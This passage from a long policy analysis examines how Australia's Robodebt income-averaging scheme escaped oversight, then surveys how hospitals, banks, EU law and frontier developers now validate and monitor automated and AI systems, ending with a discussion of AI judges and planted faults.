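The loss is easy to exaggerate. The Council could not have stopped Robodebt by itself, because it only gave advice and had no power to audit a program or switch one off. The principles were also not forgotten. *Computer says no* (2017), an article in the law journal The Judicial Review, discussed them while Robodebt was running. The Ombudsman, the privacy regulator and the Attorney-General's Department also published an updated guide on 8 November 2019, eleven days before the government abandoned the method at the centre of Robodebt.

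### How averaging created a debt

Australian benefit recipients report their income every fortnight, and the more they earn in that fortnight, the smaller their payment. Employers separately tell the tax office how much they paid each person over the year. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had for years compared the two sets of figures to find people who had reported too little.

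The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, described the old procedure in an overview chapter that the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces. Each year, officers took about 20,000 files with large discrepancies. An officer read each file, contacted the person, and, if necessary, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records.

Robodebt removed the officer from most cases. The program compared the two sets of figures, and the person got a letter with instructions to go online and explain any difference. If the person did not reply, could not explain it, or agreed with the employer's total, the program divided that total evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight as if the average were the person's real income.

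Suppose Ben earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, when his job ends. From January to June he has no work, claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight, and truthfully reports no income. The rules let him earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and take away 50 cents for each dollar above that. (Ben and the amounts are invented, and the real rules are more complicated.)

Ben's employer reports $26,000 for the financial year, which runs from July to June. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is $1,000 a fortnight. At that income, Ben would lose half of the $900 above the limit, leaving a benefit of $50. He received $500, so the program calculates an overpayment of $450 in each of his 13 fortnights on benefit, or $5,850 altogether. Robodebt usually added a 10% penalty, which takes the demand to $6,435, although Ben owes nothing.

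Under Robodebt, a welfare recipient might not learn of a debt until a debt collector called. Letters went to the address on file, which could be five years old, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. Other recipients might log on, see the right employer and the right total income, and confirm them. Nobody warned them that confirming the total could lead to a debt.

The same $26,000 could belong to people with very different histories, all of whom claimed benefits for the same 13 fortnights:

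| What the person earned | Real overpayment | Overpayment by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Ben: $26,000 before January, nothing afterwards | $0 | $5,850 |
| $25,000 before January, then $1,000 in one fortnight that the person did not report | $450 | $5,850 |
| $1,000 every fortnight all year, none of it reported while on benefit | $5,850 | $5,850 |

No calculation from the annual total can tell these three people apart. Payslips can, which is why officers used to ask for them.

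The nuclear guidelines' checks for logical faults would have found nothing wrong here, because the rules are consistent with each other. One test case like Ben's would have revealed the problem. Human Services also had the results of about 20,000 manual reviews a year, and running the averaging method over a few hundred of those files would presumably have shown how often it was wrong. The department launched the online system nationally in September 2016 without properly evaluating its pilots, and planned to test the screens on users in 2017.

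A knowledge engineer who wanted to automate the officers' work would have asked them how they settled a discrepancy. In 2025 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission heard evidence that officers had long used averaging, but only as a last resort, after a thorough search for better information. Several officials from Social Services, the department in charge of benefits law, had told the Royal Commission that they knew of no such practice. The anti-corruption commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that Robodebt used averaging on people who did not respond, without an officer first doing that search.

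### Half a million people

The last stage of the online trial covered about 1,000 people. After the national launch, the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, as many as its officers used to review in a year. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaged earnings, 76% of everyone the online system had dealt with.

By then newspapers had reported many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of the debts from debt collectors. There were also reports of a young man's suicide. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister explaining how averaging produced mistakes. The department paused the system in January 2017 to fix practical problems, then resumed it with averaging still in place.

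Robodebt ended because two recipients went to the Federal Court. In the first case, Human Services recalculated the recipient's debt as zero, hoping to end the proceedings, but its lawyers also suggested consulting the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged data alone. Eight days later it settled the second case, and the court declared that such data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

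The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, and Scott Morrison, by then prime minister, apologized in June 2020, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. He puts the amount the government had to repay or write off at $1.751 billion, rising to $2.4 billion after a further settlement in 2025. The court approved that settlement's $475 million of extra compensation in June 2026.

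The 2015 budget had forecast savings of $1.7 billion over five years from the package that included Robodebt, most of them from Robodebt itself.

### Robodebt against the Council's values

Robodebt violated all five of the values that the Council had tried to protect:

| Value | What happened |
|---|---|
| Lawfulness | The department averaged income, although the law bases benefits on actual income in each fortnight |
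| Fairness | People had to disprove debts up to five years old, after the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months |
| Rationality | Officials treated a yearly total as evidence of earnings in a particular fortnight |
| Openness | Debt notices did not explain the calculation |
| Efficiency | The online system worked so badly that the department hired large numbers of extra staff, and it never reached the forecast savings |

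The department also left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters on purpose, so that people would have to respond online.

The Council's position on discretion would have ruled out the scheme in this form. An official has to be satisfied on the evidence that a debt exists before raising it. The Ombudsman's 2019 guide lists this kind of decision among those that need judgment, but Robodebt replaced that judgment with a calculation.

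However, the Federal Court objected to the evidence, not to the use of a computer. Since 2001 the law had allowed the head of the department to use computer programs to make social security decisions. An officer who averaged Ben's income on paper and sent him the same bill would have been just as wrong. Keeping a person in the process therefore helps only if that person looks for better evidence, as officers used to. The Royal Commission thought officers would often have done so. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes the Commission's finding that removing the human element from the scheme "was a key factor in the harm it did".

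### The lawyers

In late 2014, before Robodebt started, in-house lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March the draft Cabinet paper said that no legislation was necessary and did not mention averaging. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

The Royal Commission suggests that officials might have wanted to avoid legislation because Parliament would have had to retrospectively change the terms on which people had received benefits years earlier, and the opposition would certainly have objected.

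When the scheme drew criticism in early 2017, Social Services obtained a second opinion from one of its own lawyers. The lawyer wrote that the department could use averaged income "as a last resort", but cited no statute or court case. In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, wrote in a draft that the law did not permit averaging. The department did not have the draft finalized or act on it, and the scheme ran for another 15 months.

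### The Ombudsman

The Ombudsman began investigating in January 2017, ten years after McMillan had warned about wrongly assessed debts. The Ombudsman considered whether averaging was legal, and Social Services gave him the 2017 opinion but not the one from 2014. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over and said that Human Services had since changed the process so that recipients could correct the tax data. That was untrue, because the plan had always allowed recipients to do this.

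The Ombudsman had received two contradictory opinions and a weak explanation, but he decided not to raise the question of legality in his report. He concluded in April 2017 that the system produced accurate debts from the available information. By that test, Ben's $5,850 counts as accurate, because the available information is an annual total and the division is correct. In effect, the Ombudsman had verified the system without validating it. Ministers cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. When he raised the matter again in 2018, officials persuaded him to leave it out of his next report.

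The Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior Social Services official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that a Human Services manager had intentionally misled Social Services officers while the departments were preparing the Cabinet paper. It found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but referred neither for prosecution because there was not enough evidence admissible in a criminal court.

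The Ombudsman's office was partly a victim, but it relied on the departments it was investigating to tell it whether their own scheme was legal. An independent lawyer could have answered that question from the text of the Social Security Act.

### The tribunal

Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed decisions afresh for free. Several of its members set aside Robodebt claims because an average could not prove what somebody had earned. Human Services applied each ruling only to the person who had appealed and kept using averages to calculate other people's debts.

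The government could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level, which might have settled the law for every case. It never did, and the lower level's rulings were not public. Terry Carney, a former tribunal member who wrote the 2026 article, calls this "gaming" the review system. His criticism of income averaging, which a tribunal member relied on in 2018, was part of the reason Social Services consulted the law firm Clayton Utz.

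Carney calculates that only about 400 of the 794,000 debts, or one in 2,000, reached the tribunal. People had to understand a debt before they could challenge it, and then go through an internal review before they could appeal to the tribunal.

Four hundred cases would have been plenty to reveal a pattern, but the department had not labelled the Robodebt cases. To count them for the Royal Commission, staff had to search debt files by hand for people whose earnings were suspiciously stable from one fortnight to the next. Most recipients' earnings vary, so a long run of equal amounts suggested averaging. A program could have searched for such runs in 2016, much as researchers at the Brigham found failed alerts by graphing how often they appeared.

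### What the government has repaired

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (July 2023) made 57 recommendations, two of which deal directly with automation. The first is a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, under which people could seek review and read a plain explanation of how the process works, and independent experts could examine the rules. The second is a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. In both cases, the Royal Commission said only that the government "should consider" acting.

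In November 2023 the government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. It could accept these two recommendations without promising to create anything.

| Reform | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Revive the Administrative Review Council | Law since October 2024 |
| Replace the tribunal with one that can refer systemic problems | Law since October 2024 |
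| Require departments to help the Ombudsman's investigations | In place, according to the government |
| Tell people when a program makes significant decisions about them | Law from 10 December 2026 |
| Pass a general legal framework for automated decisions | Consultation in November 2024, no law by April 2026 |
| Create a body to audit automated decisions | Still under consideration when the consultation opened, and no body by April 2026 |
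| End the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents | Rejected |

The Council's four new members started on 12 December 2024, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Appointments to re-establish the Administrative Review Council*. The Council can inquire into systemic problems, publish guidance and support training, but it is still an advisory body.

The consultation paper on a legal framework found 46 Acts that already allow automated decisions, with safeguards that vary between Acts. Most of the systems are simple sets of rules, which the paper does not define as AI. The paper also mentions that automation can contribute to officials losing their skills.

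The Commonwealth Ombudsman published a new edition of the guide, *Automated Decision-making*, in March 2025. It covers the same six areas as the 2019 edition, including transparency and whether automation is suitable, and it is still advisory.

The disclosure rule that starts on 10 December requires an organization to say in its privacy policy that a program uses personal information to make decisions with a significant effect on people, but not to explain how. Under this rule, Human Services would have had to disclose that a computer was involved in Ben's debt, but it could have left out the averaging.

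### Two early tests

The new arrangements have already had a test. In 2024 a senior panel of the old tribunal found that the government had apparently allocated a recipient's earnings to the wrong fortnights. This fault differed from averaging but was similar enough to be alarming. Carney reports that officials suspended recovery of the affected debts reasonably quickly. The new tribunal's president referred the matter to the Council as its first systemic issue, four days after the members started work. In March 2025 the Council decided not to hold an inquiry.

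The second case went worse. From April 2022, an automated system did not follow the law when it cancelled the benefits of jobseekers who broke the conditions for receiving them. The responsible department discovered this itself, very late, rather than through a tribunal case. It then paused the cancellations.

Carney concludes that the reforms do fairly well at protecting individuals who appeal, but do much less about faults that affect thousands of people at once. That seems right, because the tribunal can refer only the problems it sees, and if one debt in 2,000 reaches it, a program can do a great deal of damage before the tribunal can refer the problem. He also doubts that, without a change of government, the old system would have ended a scheme like Robodebt if the scheme had been legal.

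Departments elsewhere have found it harder to stop. When a similar fault in matching earnings to payment periods came to light in Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, the government successfully argued that rebuilding the system would cost too much.

### The aged-care dispute

An opinion article in The New Daily (April 2026) compared Robodebt with the software now used to assess people for aged care. According to the article, people who challenge a result can at best get another assessment, after which the system decides again, and no human ever makes the final decision.

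Official documents support only part of this. The Attorney-General's Department lists aged care among the areas where the law lets agencies automate decisions. The claim about reviews is more surprising, because the tribunal can normally replace an official's decision with its own. An exception for aged care would have to be written into legislation, and without the text of that provision the claim is best treated as an allegation. The article also reports experts' warnings of inaccurate results, but these are weaker evidence than a measured error rate.

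Its complaint that nothing has changed since the Royal Commission is too strong, because there is a new tribunal and the Council has been revived, but it is fair about the legal framework and the audit body. If the claim about reviews is true, the system breaks the Council's oldest rule, that people should keep ultimate control of decisions.

### Lost capacity or ignored capacity

The evidence suggests that the government had the capacity to oversee an automated system like Robodebt but ignored it because ministers wanted savings. The alternative explanation, that the government had lost this capacity, fits the evidence less well.

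In 2015 the government had most of the five abilities. Human Services knew where the averaging was happening, even if it did not label the cases. Officers could work out a debt from payslips and did so for 20,000 files a year. Lawyers at Social Services found the fault before the launch, and tribunal members later traced bad debts to averaging. Managers could also stop the system. They paused it in January 2017, and in 2019 they ended averaging about two months after the Solicitor-General's advice.

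The Anti-Corruption Commission's findings are the best evidence for lost capacity. The Commission attributes the Human Services manager's misconduct partly to the compliance branch's "profound ignorance of social security law and legislation". The branch did not properly involve its own department's lawyers, and it worked to an unrealistic timetable. Two of the officials who developed the plan honestly believed that it changed nothing important, since officers had always averaged as a last resort.

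On this account, ministers had little chance of noticing the problem. The proposal was one of 51 in the social services budget, and the Cabinet committee worked mainly from short summaries. The Royal Commission had suggested that Morrison, then the social services minister, must have known that the Cabinet paper was wrong or misleading. The Anti-Corruption Commission disagreed, finding that he had relied on his department's advice. It also found that neither he nor three others referred by the Royal Commission had engaged in corrupt conduct.

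But the branch may never have known the law well, so its ignorance in 2015 does not show that it had lost knowledge. If ignorance had been the main problem, correct information should have solved it. Officials received correct information from their own lawyers in 2014, from the tribunal after the launch, and from Clayton Utz in 2018, and each time the averaging continued.

Politics alone does not fully explain Robodebt either. The government that took office in 2022 had an obvious interest in blaming its predecessor's ministers for ignoring warnings, as it did in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. But the party that wanted the scheme's savings ended it in 2019, while still in power, when it faced a court case that it expected to lose. If the scheme had depended only on that party's wish for savings, it should have lasted until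 the party lost power.

An organization's capacity to oversee an automated system is worth much less when the organization gains from the system's errors. Digital's own factory had to deal with XCON's mistakes, such as a wrong cable, so the people who noticed them wanted them fixed. Human Services, by contrast, recorded Robodebt's mistakes as savings, and the cost fell on people like Ben. The department therefore had a financial reason not to look closely, and the Ombudsman and the tribunal depended on it for information or action.

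By ignoring this capacity, the department may also have begun to lose it. Robodebt took officers off routine discrepancy checks, and when the online system failed, the department filled the gap with short-term and agency staff. If the scheme had run for ten years instead of four, the department might have had few people left who had ever worked out a debt from payslips.

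## Who oversees narrow AI today, and with what skills

Robodebt's averaging was simple arithmetic, so anybody with a person's payslips could show that a debt was wrong. Many systems that hospitals and banks now use are trained models, which a computer produces by adjusting numerical weights until the answers fit many past cases. Nobody writes rules for these models, so overseers can't read a model as they could read a rule base, and they usually can't change it either.

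### Ana's claim under a trained model

Suppose the benefits office retires its four rules and trains a model on 200,000 old claims and their results. The model gives each new claim a score from 0 to 1, and the office pays anyone who scores above 0.5. Ana scores 0.2. (The model and its scores are invented.)

Because of the mistaken word "household" in Rule 4, people like Ana were wrongly refused for two years, and those refusals are among the 200,000 examples. The model has therefore learned to count the whole household's income, and there is no longer a Rule 4 that anyone could correct.

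A tester can still find the fault by experiment. She submits Ana's claim again with the mother's pension cut from $160 a week to nothing. If the score jumps to 0.9, the claim failed because of the pension, which by law shouldn't count. This works if the tester knows the law well enough to suspect the pension, or has the patience to vary everything. On a form with 60 fields, varying everything takes 60 tests per claim for single fields and another 1,770 for pairs.

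A trained model is also harder to repair. Somebody has to correct or remove the old refusals and retrain the model. Retraining may change any of the weights, so the new model may decide unrelated claims differently, and the office has to validate all of it again. After an edit to Rule 4, the office could have concentrated its checks on claims near the income limit.

Readable rules were not always easier to oversee, since nobody could predict what XCON's 6,200 rules would do together. But institutions sometimes owe people a reason for a decision. *From gatekeeper to coach*, an article about bank risk managers, describes a large bank that started using opaque models for lending decisions, although US fair lending rules entitle rejected applicants to know why they were turned down. One of the bank's own risk managers had to raise the problem.

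A model's performance can decline even if nobody changes the model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists this "drift" among the things that make AI harder to oversee than earlier automation. The Brigham's amiodarone alert failed in much the same way when the drug's code changed, but the cause was plain once someone looked at the rule.

### One supplier, many hospitals

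Digital wrote XCON's rules and could change them, whereas hospitals mostly buy their models. According to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, a US government analysis, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, for tasks such as spotting patients likely to deteriorate. Of those hospitals, 80% got at least some of it from the company that supplies their electronic records, and 50% had built some themselves.

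One health records company served 1,197 of the 2,080 hospitals that answered the question about using predictive AI. Among its customers, 90% used it, compared with 50% of other companies' customers. A mistake in one of its models could therefore affect hundreds of hospitals at once, whereas a wrong rule in a 1980s expert system usually affected only one company.

Sharing a supplier could also help, because one careful check can serve every customer. Epic, a large medical records company, sold a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that an outside evaluation gave it a score of 0.63, far below what the company had advertised. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so a coin toss would get 0.5. Every hospital that read about the evaluation learned of the problem.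 But a hospital that finds a similar fault on its own wards has no general duty to tell the others, and the FDA's looser 2026 guidance did not add one.

Suppliers also decide when a model changes. *From scanner to scalpel* explains that a device maker in the United States can agree certain changes with the FDA in advance, along with the method for testing them. This partly solves the old problem of needing a fresh submission for every change. But a hospital that tested a model in March may be running a different one by September, so it needs to repeat the test.

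Most hospitals that use predictive AI say they test it. In 2024, 82% reported checking at least some of their models for accuracy, and 71% reported checking all or most, up from 63% a year earlier. The share that reported checking all or most of their models for bias rose from 44% to 57% over the same period.

These are the hospitals' own reports, and only about half of those invited replied. Another 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" on accuracy, 21% on bias and 18% on whether anybody monitored the models in use. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. If that person doesn't know whether anyone checks the models, any checking probably does little good.

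*Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites lower figures, apparently from the 2023 round of the same survey: 61% checked accuracy locally and 44% checked for bias. These figures may be lower because they count only checks on a hospital's own patients, the kind that would have revealed the sepsis model's problems. Rural hospitals and those in poor areas checked least.

It's also unclear who is in charge. Three-quarters of hospitals held several groups accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. Gaube and colleagues think that oversight often has to be spread out. A radiologist can correct one report, but only somebody looking at thousands of reports will see a model drifting. They add that each person needs an explicit task and the power to act on what they find.

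### How US banks learned to check models

Banks have had more practice at this than hospitals. They use models to decide who gets a loan, to price investments and to work out how much capital they need. In April 2011 two regulators set out how banks should check them, in the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). (The OCC, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7.)

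Its main principle was "effective challenge," meaning that informed people should look for a model's weaknesses and be able to get it changed. They need a reason to look hard, the competence to find weaknesses, and enough influence to make the bank act. By this standard, AccComp's accountants lacked the competence to challenge FAMSyst. The Australian lawyers who objected to averaging in 2014 had the competence but not the influence.

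Under the guidance, validators were generally people who had not built or used the model and had no stake in its approval. They examined the model's design and the data behind it, watched the model in use, and compared its predictions with what happened. The bank was to review every model at least once a year and restrict or reject any with serious faults.

If a model predicts that, on average, 2% of a bank's 5,000 new loans will go bad within a year, the bank should expect about 100 bad loans, give or take about 10 by chance. If 135 go bad, the model probably underestimates the risk. The validator then compares the result with other lenders' losses, because many borrowers fail together in a recession, and even a decent model can then greatly underestimate losses.

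The guidance also told banks to track overrides, the cases where staff decide against the model. If the model rejects applicants with at least a 5% chance of default and loan officers approve 300 of them anyway, the bank should expect 15 or more defaults. If only six occur, which would happen by luck less than one time in a hundred, the officers are noticing something that the model doesn't account for. Hospitals had the same kind of data in their dismissed alerts, but for years few of them used it.

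None of this requires a readable model, so bank validation suits trained models better than the logical checks for rule bases do. It does require data on outcomes, and a bank usually learns only whether borrowers repaid, not whether rejected applicants would have. The override check is one of the few ways to find out, and it depends on the bank still employing officers who can judge an applicant without the model.

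One passage, written four years before Robodebt, reads like a description of it. The regulators warned that people who use a model seldom object to errors in their own favour, and may think it is safe because its results look good for the institution. They told banks to seek criticism from outside the business using the model.

### What validators say about the work

The guidance seems to have changed how banks are staffed. RMA Journal's *Highlights and Analysis from RMA's Second Model Risk Management Survey* reports a median of two model developers for every validator. A specialist interviewed there believed, without giving a count, that validators had been far scarcer around 2000. The guidance may not be the only cause, since other things changed in those years, including a financial crisis. Still, none of the users of 1980s expert systems had so large a profession devoted entirely to questioning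 models.

RMA, an association of bank risk managers, found in a 2024 survey of 100 senior risk staff that banks had 175 models on average, about a third of them high-risk. A bank with that many models would do about 29 validations a year if it fully validated each high-risk model every two years. If each validation took one person six weeks, which is a guess, the work would occupy about four people. A bank with 175 models could afford this, although 69% of respondents named cost as the main barrier to doing more.

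The most detailed picture comes from a survey of banks by ProSight (2026), a financial industry association, shortly before regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. In 89% of institutions, validators reported to a separate control group such as risk management. More than three-quarters of institutions reviewed their highest-risk models every year. If a review found a severe enough fault, 40% would stop using the model until somebody fixed it. Few of the organizations in the earlier cases had any such rule.

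Banks oversee vendors' models much less effectively than their own. Only 2% of respondents thought vendors did very or extremely well at describing the opaque parts of their models. Almost half said no more than a tenth of their vendors supplied evidence of independent validation. Yet 96% had not dropped any vendor over such failings in three years. ProSight's Will Kutteh explains that building a replacement often costs too much. A validator can write a severe report about a vendor's model, but the vendor knows the bank will probably renew the contract.

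The newest systems get the least scrutiny. The share of institutions that listed their AI systems separately from their other models rose from 14% in 2025 to 59% in 2026. Of the respondents, 42% said they never validated the AI on the separate list, and another 38% said they did so only sometimes. Most (71%) relied on a person to review the output, while 10% measured how often a system made things up. Human review without measurement is roughly what the FDA assumed in 1987, and it has the same weaknesses, since reviewers can lack time, skill or information.

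*Model Risk Benchmarking*, a 2026 study of 44 banks, found that validators were getting more AI work without more resources, and that a third of banks kept no logs for generative AI. Without logs, nobody can reconstruct what a system told a customer. According to *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, a report from the same study, many banks also had no written plan for the failure of their most important models. Validators at these banks might well find a fault, but the bank would have to improvise after switching the model off.

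### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the regulators withdrew the 2011 guidance, which banks and their suppliers had relied on heavily, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced a shorter replacement, aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and said examiners would not criticize a bank for departing from it.

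The new text keeps the idea of effective challenge, including the need for independence, but drops the fixed yearly review and lets the frequency of checks depend on the model. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* also says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organizes its risk staff. This is a change of emphasis, since the 2011 text had already said that actions mattered more than reporting lines.

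There is a good argument for the change. Banks complained that they had to check harmless models too often, and a validator who spends a month on a trivial model can't spend that month on a dangerous one. The regulators can still act if poor model management makes a bank unsafe.

The scope of the guidance is harder to defend. It leaves out rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so it would not cover a lending program like Ana's four rules. It also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps on their own, because they are new and changing quickly. It still covers statistical models, which banks already know how to check. The OCC said in April that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI. Until they issue firmer guidance, each bank decides for itself how to control its newest systems.

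It is hard to say how well regulators' staff understand these systems. *CBA Comment on Docket OSTP TECH 2025 0067* (2025), from the Consumer Bankers Association, a lobby group for banks, asks the government to close gaps in AI knowledge among agency staff. This is weak evidence, because the comment gives no figures and the association wants examiners to worry less about AI. But a regulator that excludes a technology from its guidance gives its examiners fewer chances to learn about it.

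### Europe's duty to have competent overseers

The European Union went further and made human oversight a legal duty. Under its AI Act, people must be able to oversee any "high-risk" system, a category that includes many medical tools and decisions about public benefits. An organization that uses one must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, explain how these duties apply to hospitals, which must also monitor the system and keep its logs. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whereas Australia's advice that officials should be able to check decisions by hand carried no penalty.

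It is less clear how a hospital would know whether its overseers were still competent. Training records show that someone attended a course, but the key user at AccComp attended courses and the rest of the office still lost the skill.

Hospitals were not ready in any case. Dennstädt and colleagues cite a study for the EU in which 26% of hospital representatives felt prepared for the Act. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them:

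| New date | What has to comply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems that stand alone |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems built into products |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems for public authorities that were already on the market |

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the first two dates, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the first. The last is in the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Other systems already on the market are exempt from the duties unless their makers change the design significantly, so an organization that buys early can avoid the rules for years.

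The official reason for the delay, given in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that the technical standards, the national authorities and the bodies that assess compliance were all behind schedule. The delay was reasonable, because a company can't easily prove that it meets an unfinished standard.

The same regulation softened a broader duty. Organizations used to have to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding. Small firms had complained about the burden. The stricter duty for people who oversee high-risk systems remains, but fewer clerks and nurses will get training that their employer must be able to defend as adequate.

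The preamble to the Act excludes from its definition of AI systems based only on rules that people wrote to carry out operations automatically, which seems to cover every expert system. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) nevertheless count expert systems as AI, including the early ones for medical diagnosis, because these systems draw conclusions from the knowledge that experts put into them. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), written by lawyers for Data Protection Report, describes this part of the guidelines as unclear.

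Under the Commission's guidelines, MYCIN would count as AI, and Ana's four rules probably would too, since an engine chains them together. Robodebt probably would not, because its averaging was one fixed calculation. The Act would then cover MYCIN, which no hospital ever used, but not Robodebt, which wrongly billed about half a million people. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's highest court may eventually decide otherwise.

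### Duties on the companies that build general systems

The newest duties apply to the companies that develop the most capable AI, rather than to the hospitals, banks and agencies that use it. At first, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks voluntarily. These describe the dangerous abilities the companies test for and what they will do if a model has them.

A California law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to publish such a framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers. It does not require an independent audit, so California depends largely on what developers and their staff choose to tell it. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. Those whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according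 to Eduverse's copy of the text.

A developer's tests might find a dangerous fault before it reaches thousands of customers, which no single hospital could do. But they won't show whether a particular ward has anyone who can tell when the advice is wrong. Digital learned of XCON's problem with incomplete orders only because people at the plant complained.

Artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, may arrive before this oversight is fully in place. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, estimated that it could arrive around 2030. His co-founder Shane Legg has for years given it about a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. If it came early in 2028, Europe's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems would be a few months old, and those for AI built into products would not yet apply.

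Both men have first-hand knowledge of the technology, and both work for a company that benefits if people believe them. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations have to redesign their work before a new tool is much use to them. Rapid progress in AI's abilities doesn't refute this, since their argument is about how fast people put AI to use.

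ProSight's survey of banks gives some support to each side. Generative AI was already the most widely used kind, at 75%. But only 29% of respondents said that any AI system at their institution had reached continuous, supervised use, and 11% used AI agents. If that gap persists, banks have more time to prepare than Legg's date suggests. But a bank can close the gap quickly by switching on a feature that its software supplier has already installed.

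### AI as a checking tool

According to *Model Risk Benchmarking*, banks now use language models to judge the output of other language models, though few let the judging model give final approval.

The case for screening answers with an AI judge rests mostly on volume. Suppose a bank's assistant sends customers 50,000 answers a month and 1% of them are wrong. Reading them all at five minutes each would take more than 4,000 hours. An AI judge that catches 80% of the wrong answers and mistakenly flags 2% of the good ones would pass 1,390 answers to a human validator, including 400 of the 500 errors. The validator could read these in about three weeks. If a team with a flat budget had no judge and the validator read 1,390 answers picked at random instead, only about 14 of them would be wrong.

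The objection is that the validator stops practising on ordinary cases. After a year, the validator has spent that time reading only answers that a machine had already marked as suspicious, without having to find an error unprompted. The doctors in the Polish study may have lost some of their attention in a similar way. The 100 errors that the judge misses are also likely to be subtle, especially if the judge comes from the same supplier as the assistant and has the same blind spots. Over time, fewer people at the bank would be able to recognize those errors.

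The objection is stronger for banks that let the judge replace people than for those that use it to direct them. The errors the judge misses are still hard to measure. They make up about one in 500 of the answers it passes, so a validator who read 200 of those would probably find none. A better check is to plant known faults, as SAIC did with nuclear software in the 1990s. Each month the bank could slip 50 wrong answers into a batch and have the validator read it without seeing the judge's flags. The bank would then learn how many the judge and the validator each caught, and the validator would get some practice.
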